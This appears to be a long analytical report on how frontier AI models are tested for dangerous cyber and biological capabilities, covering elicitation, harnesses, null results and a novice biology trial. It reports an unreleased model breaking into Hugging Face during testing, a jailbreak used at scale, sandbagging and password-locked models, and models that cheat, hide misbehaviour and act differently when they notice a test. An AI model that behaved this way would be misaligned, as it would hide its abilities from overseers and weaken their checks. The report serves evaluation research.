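OpenAI's cyber-security tests in the summer of 2026 support the reply, because they gave a warning before release and the company acted on it. The company's "Critical" threshold covers models that can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In searches lasting several days, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found credible flaws in widely used, well-protected software but did not produce a complete working attack, and the company rated it High. The next model, Astra, did better, and on 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing any work on Astra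 that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after further tests.

In another case, the warning came later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that during testing, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart had raised this problem in general terms two years earlier. A warning sign is useful only if the dangerous ability arrives noticeably after it, and nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how long it will be.

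A test for danger also becomes less useful once models score near the maximum, because it can no longer separate a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. OpenAI had to replace its old capture-the-flag challenges because models were solving nearly all of them. It picked 63 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7% on those.

The reply therefore holds when a test finds a danger, but developers also use the same tests to conclude that a danger is absent. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to build a working attack as evidence that it was below Critical, and extended the conclusion to two smaller models because they had done worse on other tests. This is fairly defensible in cyber security, because the model was attacking copies of real software, a task very close to the danger itself. Evaluators can't test biological dangers that directly,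 so ruling them out depends much more on the proxy.

### Who has the knowledge?

Developers already get much of their biological expertise from outside organisations. Gryphon Scientific helped write two of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5, and the virology questions came from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk.

SecureBio also runs its own tests. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it kept control of its methods, while OpenAI suggested how to get the most out of the model. Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The more useful result came from a test about evading the safety screening of DNA orders. An early version of Astra, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests, though earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this flaw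 to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request.

Specialists may also identify a threat that the developer's framework leaves out. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people who are skilled in the laboratory but have little computing experience. OpenAI's High threshold describes novices, so it does not cover them. The Critical threshold covers experts, but only if the model enables them to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A skilled biologist who needs a model's help to reproduce a known threat fits neither definition.

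Government testers contribute knowledge of real targets. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts. The institute judged that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended networks if it already had access and was told to attack. It also cautioned that the simulated networks were simpler and smaller than real ones, a judgement that requires some knowledge of how companies defend themselves. Private organisations may be unable to write a full threat model for nuclear weapons because so much of the knowledge is classified. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological risks on its research list and plans to consult the US government about them.

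However, Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, which found that experts disagree widely about how much AI adds to biological risk. A developer can therefore influence the threat model through its choice of advisers, even if they all say what they believe.

Developers change their minds as well. In April 2025 OpenAI split up a category called "model autonomy". It kept the part about AI improving itself on the main list and moved two others to the research list, saying their threat models were not yet mature enough. These were the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and the ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the following year. Nobody can say whether closer tracking would have prevented it, but the danger was evidently less remote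 than its place on the research list suggested. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and, in the company's view, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

A blog post entitled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised the 2025 version's High threshold for cyber security as vague. It also objected that the threshold refers to models that automate attacks, when AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. The outside critic needed only the published wording to make these points, not access to a model. Disputing a rating is harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that GPT-6.2 has reached the Critical level in biology, which agrees with OpenAI's rating of High, but admits to not being confident. An outside commentator who has only the system card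 can hardly be more confident than that.

### What secrecy hides

System cards leave out some details for good reason. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would come up with dangerous ideas in response to simple, open-ended prompts. The experts worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. Turner records that OpenAI published only their overall verdict that the model showed weakness at this kind of thinking and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Publishing the detailed findings might have helped an attacker. But readers of the system card have to trust the verdict without knowing which ideas the experts tried or how they judged the answers.

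Another legitimate reason for evaluators to keep test questions private is that a model might otherwise learn the answers during training. To avoid this, OpenAI based TroubleshootingBench on procedures that are not available online.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to have independent experts assess their assumptions, and to publish those assumptions only where this would not alert criminals to new methods. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government institutes run secure registries, where independent reviewers could examine the design of a sensitive study before it begins. Under both arrangements, the public would still rely on specialists, but ones with less at stake than the developer. Because biosecurity experts disagree so much, both arrangements would work best if several reviewers with different views saw the material.

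OpenAI did not publish its internal biology thresholds, and neither danger nor the risk of leaking test answers explains why. Publishing a rule that a model counts as High once it beats the median expert on a certain number of tests would not teach anyone how to grow a virus. METR suggests that developers could update concrete thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. Someone who knows no virology could then at least check that the company had not changed the threshold after seeing the score.

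## How much does a result depend on the tester's skill?

Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the score depends on how well the tester uses the model. A model given a vague instruction and a faulty tool may fail at a task it could otherwise do easily. Evaluators therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which the AI Security Institute describes as part science and part craft. The Institute's protocol, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

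The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability an AI system shows in a test and the ability a more skilled or better-resourced user could draw out of it. A government could hire people with the general skill to help close this gap, but some techniques also need things that only the developer can supply.

| Technique | What the tester does | Access needed | Know-how needed |
|---|---|---|---|
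| Prompting | Rewords the task, adds examples, asks for a plan | An ordinary account | Experience with the model, some knowledge of the subject |
| Tools and harness | Provides a command line, a browser, a memory and ways to recover from mistakes | An ordinary account that lets software send the requests | Software engineering, and a sense of which tools suit the model |
| Attempts and budget | Lets the model work for longer or try again | An ordinary account with high limits, and money | Statistics, and a view of what an attacker could afford |
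| Removing refusals | Uses a version that refuses less, or tricks the model into answering | A special version from the developer, or none if tricks work | Skill at getting round safeguards |
| Further training | Trains the model on examples of the task | The model's weights (its internal numbers) or a training service | Machine-learning engineering, and good examples |

### Prompts, tools and budgets

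Anyone can try different prompts, but a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, warns that an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. An evaluator who gives every model the same prompt may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

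A result can also depend on the harness the tester chooses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four harnesses on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet in one harness and came last in another. The comparison used only 15 tasks for each combination of model and harness, but someone choosing the best model from a single harness could easily have chosen wrongly.

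Allowing more attempts also raises scores. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks, the model solved 66.7% of them on a single attempt and 90.5% at least once in five attempts, according to OpenAI's system card, though both figures have wide margins of error. Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. A criminal targeting thousands of careless companies can fail often, while a spy who must not set off an alarm may have only one chance.

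Evaluators often set a model's computing budget in tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The Institute, where most of these researchers work, suspects that extra budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

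Hacking is one of those cases. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the Institute estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of the models could complete the attack.

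Outsiders can buy tokens, which are not especially expensive. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the Institute reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. At that price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. But the Institute also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens adds only about as much as going from 5 to 10 million did. If the score is still rising when the evaluator has to stop, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

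Evaluators need some knowledge of the hazard, as well as money, to decide how much feedback a realistic test should give the model. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers, and in some runs told them whether each one was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting added about 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because hackers usually find out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but a novice following a model's advice in a laboratory might wait days to learn that a step had failed.

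### Refusals and further training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a dangerous task may reflect refusals rather than inability. Because an attacker may find a way past the refusals, evaluators want to know what the model can do without them. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an extra version of GPT-5.5 that refused less. CAISI's cyber experts used the version intended for release and switched to the extra one when the first refused. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, but the model still refused so often on one set of tasks that the refusals limited the analysis.

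Evaluators without such a version can look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had given them, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied it repeatedly. Few organisations employ people who can do this, and failing to find a jailbreak does not establish that none exists.

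Further training is the most powerful technique and the hardest for outsiders to use. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only if the prompt contains a password. Further training on a small number of good examples was often enough to recover the abilities without the password, even when the examples came from a narrow range of subjects. When the experimenters had no examples but could judge the quality of the answers, rewarding good ones often worked too, though less reliably.

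*The Elicitation Game* made the test harder by adding a second way to hide abilities, which disrupts the model's internal processing and resists elicitation better than a password lock. On multiple-choice questions, clever prompts recovered the abilities of both kinds of model, but steering (altering a model's internal signals while it runs) did not. On coding tasks, only further training recovered what the second method had hidden. The paper recommends further training wherever evaluators can do it. These models had been locked deliberately, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that they may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back without having been made to.

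Anyone with the engineering skill can train a model whose weights are public. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of public protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training could sometimes undo it. OpenAI trained its public model gpt-oss to be more dangerous to see how far an attacker could get. To train a closed model, an outsider needs the developer's permission and has to use whatever training service the developer offers.

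### Which failures count?

In 2024 METR published guidelines for deciding when an evaluator has tried hard enough. It gave several reasons for making the effort. Thieves might steal a model and train it further, and after a wide release, users will try many approaches the evaluator never thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test, and this is harder to get away with if the evaluator actively works on the model.

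1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best harness available.
2. Run it on practice tasks, read the records of what it did, and sort the failures by cause.
3. Repair the accidental failures and try to reduce the others. Repeat until you have dealt with every major cause, or with the five most important ones if new kinds keep appearing.
4. Run the model on held-out tasks, which played no part in the tuning.
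5. Repair any accidental failures that appear there, and let the rest stand.

METR calls an accidental failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would help on almost any task. For instance, the harness might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a change that helps on some tasks would hurt on others. A model that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators may repair a tradeoff during the final test only if they decided to do so during practice.

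Evaluators can often recognise a spurious failure without inside knowledge. METR counts a failure as a bad habit of the model if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. The failure should also recur and mostly go in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is. Some failures are harder to classify. METR treats a browsing tool's inability to read one particular website as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because a special fix for that site might help only on this test. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet followed them in a full evaluation.

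A tester's skill at finding the causes of failures can change the result. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 20 held-out tasks. A model solves 7, or 35%, and an inexperienced evaluator reports that it is below the threshold. A specialist then reads the records of the 13 failures and finds 4 in which the model had a sensible plan, but its tool for opening files returned only the first page of each file. The specialist repairs the tool and reruns those 4 tasks, and the model solves them all. The same model has now solved 11 of the 20 tasks, or 55%, so it needs the stronger safeguards.

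Repairing the file tool is fair, because a working one would help with any task and any competent attacker would have one. But suppose the specialist also notices that in 3 other failures the model left out a command it needed, and adds those 3 commands to the prompt. The model then solves 14 of the 20 tasks, or 70%. The hints work only because the specialist has seen where the model went wrong on these tasks. On 20 new tasks it would leave out other commands, and its score would probably fall back to around 55%.

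Evaluators can inflate a score without giving any hints. If a model has a 45% chance of solving each task, whichever prompt it gets, it will solve 9 out of 20 on average, but chance will often move the result up or down by two or three. An evaluator who tries ten prompts on the same 20 tasks and reports the best result will typically report about 12 out of 20, or 60%, which is over the threshold even though no prompt improved the model's chances.

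According to NAAIMES, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is reporting results on the same tasks used for tuning. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside a few tasks to explore by hand, using 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30% for the final result. An evaluator who wants 20 held-out tasks would then need 67 to 100 in total. That is a lot of work if virologists have to write each one, although NAAIMES adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages.

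The AI Security Institute's protocol, on which NAAIMES draws, puts more emphasis on designing the experiment well. Researchers set a baseline for measuring improvement, decide what kind of analysis to do, run a small pilot, and avoid tuning on the final tasks. They record both the techniques that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also consider which attackers could use a given technique, since a lone criminal may lack the skill or computing power to run a team of AI agents. As in METR's protocol, they find and fix glaring failures. The Institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms and has a working group to pass them on. These norms are much like the tacit knowledge that Collins observed among physicists, and a newcomer would have trouble learning them from a checklist.

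METR's procedure helps outsiders who lack that skill. A reviewer can read the records of the final test and confirm, without running the model again, that each failure has an explanation and a fitting category. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and would like another team to try afterwards. Success by the second team would show that the first had not done enough.

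Reading the records also guards against overestimating a model. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook.

### Do developers get more out of their own models?

METR tried to measure this in 2024 with GPT-4 and 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server or looking up facts online. It ran successive versions of the model in the same basic harness. The raw version, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded about 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version about 30%. METR estimated the gain from OpenAI's later training at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

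METR then tried to raise the model's success rate further. It wrote better prompts and gave the model tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, to choose the best one. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

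METR tentatively took this as a sign that a competently trained model is not easy to make dramatically more capable. If so, outsiders who test a finished model can expect to see most of what it can do. But judging by the same numbers, most of the improvement seems to have come from work that only OpenAI could do. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service. Few of METR's tasks were dangerous, and developers may have left more room for improvement on dangerous tasks because they have no commercial reason to optimise for them. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

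The more reassuring interpretation is now less convincing in at least one respect. METR gave its agents 500,000 tokens per task, and their performance levelled off within that limit. The models that the AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks in 2026 were still improving at a hundred times as many tokens. An outsider still using the 2024 settings would have missed much of what newer models can do.

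Researchers at Princeton University run a leaderboard that compares models on CORE-Bench, where the task is to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. To keep the comparison fair, they ran every model in the same harness, CORE-Agent, which they had built. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and when they tested it there it scored 78%. Carlini had also found grading errors, some of which penalised tiny rounding differences. After the team corrected the marks on eight tasks and dropped one that had become impossible, the score was 95%.

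With the older Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent had beaten Claude Code by almost 10 points, so the Princeton team had good reason to trust its harness until the new model arrived. The team isn't sure why that changed, but Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code. The team thinks developers have a systematic advantage because they can train a model to suit their harness, whereas outsiders have to design theirs around the model they are given. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) likewise lists developers' later training among the reasons a model can do worse in freely available harnesses.

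The advantage doesn't always appear. METR (2026) compared its own harnesses with Claude Code, using Opus 4.5, and with Codex, using GPT-5. Neither company's product seemed to do better than METR's on its mostly software-related tasks. But METR has years of practice at building harnesses, and a less experienced evaluator might not have matched the companies. It is sensible to try several harnesses and use the one that gets the highest score, as METR recommended in 2024. An evaluator with only one harness can't tell whether it is lowering the model's score, as CORE-Agent did.

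Sometimes outsiders find more than the developer reported. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported from its own tests that the model was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3, and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) describe how the model performed in their company's own platform. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which customers pay to have their systems attacked so that they can fix the weaknesses. Its platform has tools designed for language models, agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator that directs them. With GPT-5, the platform solved 79% of an internal benchmark, up from 55% with its previous mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. It also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the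 same limited time.

XBOW has a commercial interest in concluding that its platform makes the difference, and its figures don't quite support that. It compared GPT-5 with other models inside the platform, but measuring what the platform adds would require running GPT-5 with and without it on the same tasks. Still, XBOW had poor results with o3, so it found a large improvement from o3 to GPT-5 where OpenAI's tests had found none. OpenAI had warned in its system card that its results were probably lower bounds, because a better harness could raise them substantially. XBOW had a better harness because its staff knew how to break into websites, and they did not need to know how OpenAI had trained the model.

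### When the developer teaches the testers

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, advises outside evaluators to state what kind of claim they are making and choose the harness accordingly. To find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a set of harnesses chosen beforehand. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack the relevant adversary could manage. A score from a shared harness may be good for ranking models and still understate what each can do.

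OpenAI's main example is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of a long task with a summary so that the model does not lose track. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction, so an evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI also cites an outside evaluator, the AI Security Institute, which found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on one simulated attack by up to 59%. Results were still improving at the highest limit, and OpenAI tells evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

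OpenAI also gives evaluators specific advice on getting the most out of its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. Refusing this help would be unreasonable. The CORE-Bench team could have avoided underestimating Opus 4.5 by half if someone had told them earlier which harness to use. Evaluators can also check the advice by running the model with and without it and comparing the scores. On a test of dangerous abilities, a higher score can bring OpenAI stricter obligations, so advice that raises the score also goes against one of the company's interests.

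Evaluators cannot easily check whether the company has told them everything useful it knows. A developer might leave something out to keep a model below a threshold, or because the team writing the advice doesn't know what another team has discovered. Evaluators who only follow the company's recommendations will then reproduce its blind spots, and their agreement with its results will look like independent confirmation. NAAIMES tells evaluators to compare some early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This is a good way to catch a broken setup, but if the developer has also failed to bring out the model's abilities, both scores will be low and the comparison will not expose the problem.

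When Codex is the minimum requirement, evaluators can still build something better, as XBOW did with its own platform, if they have enough time and money. They may also have to accept some of what the developer tells them. When METR assessed the risks of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on its own tests and the model's written reasoning, and partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation, the model's training and other matters.

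## What does a test show when it finds no danger, or gives no clear result?

A null result is a test outcome in which the dangerous ability does not appear. Developers often use null results to argue that a model is safe to release. In doing so, they tend to assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with an ability it did not show in testing, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

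Suppose a model tries 60 times to break into a practice network and fails every time. It may lack the ability, but the failures could also have other explanations.

| Explanation | What may have happened | How an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| No ability | The model cannot find or use the weakness | Make the other explanations unlikely |
| Weak elicitation | A poor harness or a small budget held the model back | Let a second team try with better tools |
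| Refusal | The model declined to attack | Read the records, or use a version that refuses less |
| Wrong task | The practice network required a trick that real ones do not | Ask people who defend real networks |
| Too few trials | The model succeeds about once in 100 attempts | Run more attempts |
| Recognition of the test | The model behaved differently because it noticed the test | Look for signs of this in its reasoning, or alter the reasoning and compare |

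A model might also hold back on purpose, which would look the same as a lack of ability.

Nobody can directly observe that a system lacks an ability. Evaluators infer it from the system's failures once they have made other explanations unlikely, and that takes several kinds of knowledge. Anyone who reads the records will notice if the system refused a task, but only someone who knows real networks can judge whether the practice network was a fair copy. A minister who sees only the score, "0 out of 60", cannot rule out either explanation.

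### What 60 failures rule out

Mathematics helps most with the worry about too few trials. Call the chance of success on each attempt p, and assume that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest value they would keep:

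p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 60 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/60, or 5%.

Whether 5% is low enough depends on the attacker. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 55% chance of failing 60 times in a row. A criminal who could use that model against 100 similar companies would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one. The evaluator needs 300 failures with no successes to lower the bound to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. The AI Security Institute paid about $10 for each long hacking attempt, so 3,000 attempts would cost about $30,000. A government can afford that, but nobody could run 3,000 attempts with human volunteers in a biology laboratory.

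The attempts also have to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. METR runs each of its tasks six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that would take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of a task therefore often give the same result. If the 60 failures came from six runs at each of ten tasks, and the model always got the same result on a given task, the evaluator would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 5%.

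Most importantly, the bound applies only to the tested version of the model, with the same harness, prompt and budget, on similar tasks. If the harness has a broken file tool, 3,000 failures show that the model cannot do the job with that tool, but not whether it could with a working one.

### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect. Apollo, an outside evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI on its model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer. When they removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they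 inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

An evaluator who tested o3 without this editing would have underestimated the rate of misbehaviour by almost half, but would still have detected it. At a rate of 13.2%, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 60 independent trials is about 1 in 5,000. A model that behaves perfectly whenever it notices a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, is a greater worry. If it noticed every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

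Evaluators mostly look for this awareness in the chain of thought, where it doesn't always appear. When Anthropic examined the internal signals of its model Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. A newer technique, which describes a model's internal signals in ordinary language, detected signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned it. Apollo Research cites these results to argue that evaluators like itself need deeper access to models. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic.

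A model's never mentioning a test is therefore also a null result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to say that it was in a test. OpenAI warned in its system card that the model might have been less aware of being tested, or might have been aware and not revealed it.

METR, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, had a related concern. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to evade detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means that fewer reports of bad behaviour in a system card could reflect either a better model or monitoring that has stopped working. Readers can't tell which without knowing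 how the company trains and monitors its models.

### From a null result to a probability

The miss rate is the probability that a test fails to show an ability the model has. It covers every explanation in the table except that the model lacks the ability, so anyone who knows the miss rate can work out how reassuring a null result should be.

Suppose that before the test, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is capable of the dangerous task. Suppose also that an incapable model always gives a null result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the model is capable after all:

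P(capable, given a null result) = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8), where m is the miss rate

Suppose two evaluators each test the same 100 models, of which 20 are capable, and all 80 incapable models give null results. The first evaluator misses 10% of the capable models, so 2 of the 82 models with null results are capable. The second misses 60%, so 12 of the 92 models with null results are capable. A null result therefore lowers the chance that a model is capable from 20% to 2.4% with the first evaluator, but only to 13% with the second. Both evaluators could report the same score for a model, 0 out of 60.

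The starting estimate also matters. If the evaluator initially sees a 50% chance that the model is capable, perhaps because its predecessor nearly succeeded, a null result lowers that to 9% with the better test and 38% with the worse one. As models improve, the same null result on the same test becomes less reassuring.

A second null result helps only if the second test could catch what the first one missed. If two tests each miss 60% of capable models for unrelated reasons, both will miss 36% of them, and the second null result lowers the chance that the model is capable from 13% to 8%. If both tests miss the same models because both teams used the harness that the developer recommended, the chance stays at 13%.

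Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its full ability. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw in a benchmark. With a new harness from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first result wasn't quite null, but it greatly understated what the model could do.

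By Bayes' rule, if a test with a miss rate of 10% finds nothing, that is quite strong evidence that the ability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart's argument therefore holds only where nobody can justify such a low figure, and their own distinction between two kinds of risk suggests that this varies between risks. With human misuse, a miss matters only if a real attacker would succeed where the testers failed. The testers don't have to find everything the model could do, as long as they are better at using it than the attackers are. They may have a version that refuses less, or be able to train the model further, while the attackers have only an ordinary account. A hostile state could overcome that disadvantage by stealing the model's weights. So the same test might have a low miss rate for lone criminals and a high one for intelligence agencies, and someone has to know a good deal about both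 kinds of attacker to estimate those rates.

When the worry is that an AI system will cause harm on its own, testers have no attacker whose skill they can compare with theirs. The system might also pick up a skill it lacks from information it comes across while working.

One way to estimate a test's miss rate is to run it on models that certainly have the ability and count how often the test fails to find it. The experiments with password-locked models did something like this, but a deliberately locked ability may differ from one that testers miss in practice. Another way is to review old null results and count how many were later overturned. This counts only the misses that somebody has noticed, so the true rate is probably higher.

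Both methods require judgments about similarity, and outsiders who lack the relevant knowledge have to accept someone else's. A competent engineer may be able to run the test. But to say that it would have caught the ability, for example, nine times in ten, an evaluator needs to know how attackers work, which setups suit the model, and how much chance affects the scores. If a report gives a null result without an estimate of the miss rate, readers have to make that estimate themselves, and most of them can't.

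### A trial with 153 novices

In a randomised trial, statisticians can at least calculate how much of the miss rate comes from chance. The best public example on AI and biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial was much closer to the real concern than a written quiz.

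The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The researchers assigned 77 of them at random to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus commonly used in research, and measure RNA.

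The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
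| Kept cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard |
| Kept cells alive, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

The main result was null, but there were signs of a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the stage. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders success, to 2.62.

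The main comparison was likely to miss a moderate effect. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of finishing, equivalent to a rise in the completion rate from about 7% to about 12%. That miss rate is slightly worse than that of the bad test in the Bayes example. For a tripling of the odds, the miss rate was 27%.

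The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore much more informative about large effects than about small ones. Its interval excludes improvements greater than about 2.6-fold, including the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues used as an example. The trial was good evidence against the expectation that the chatbots of 2025 would turn undergraduates into virologists.

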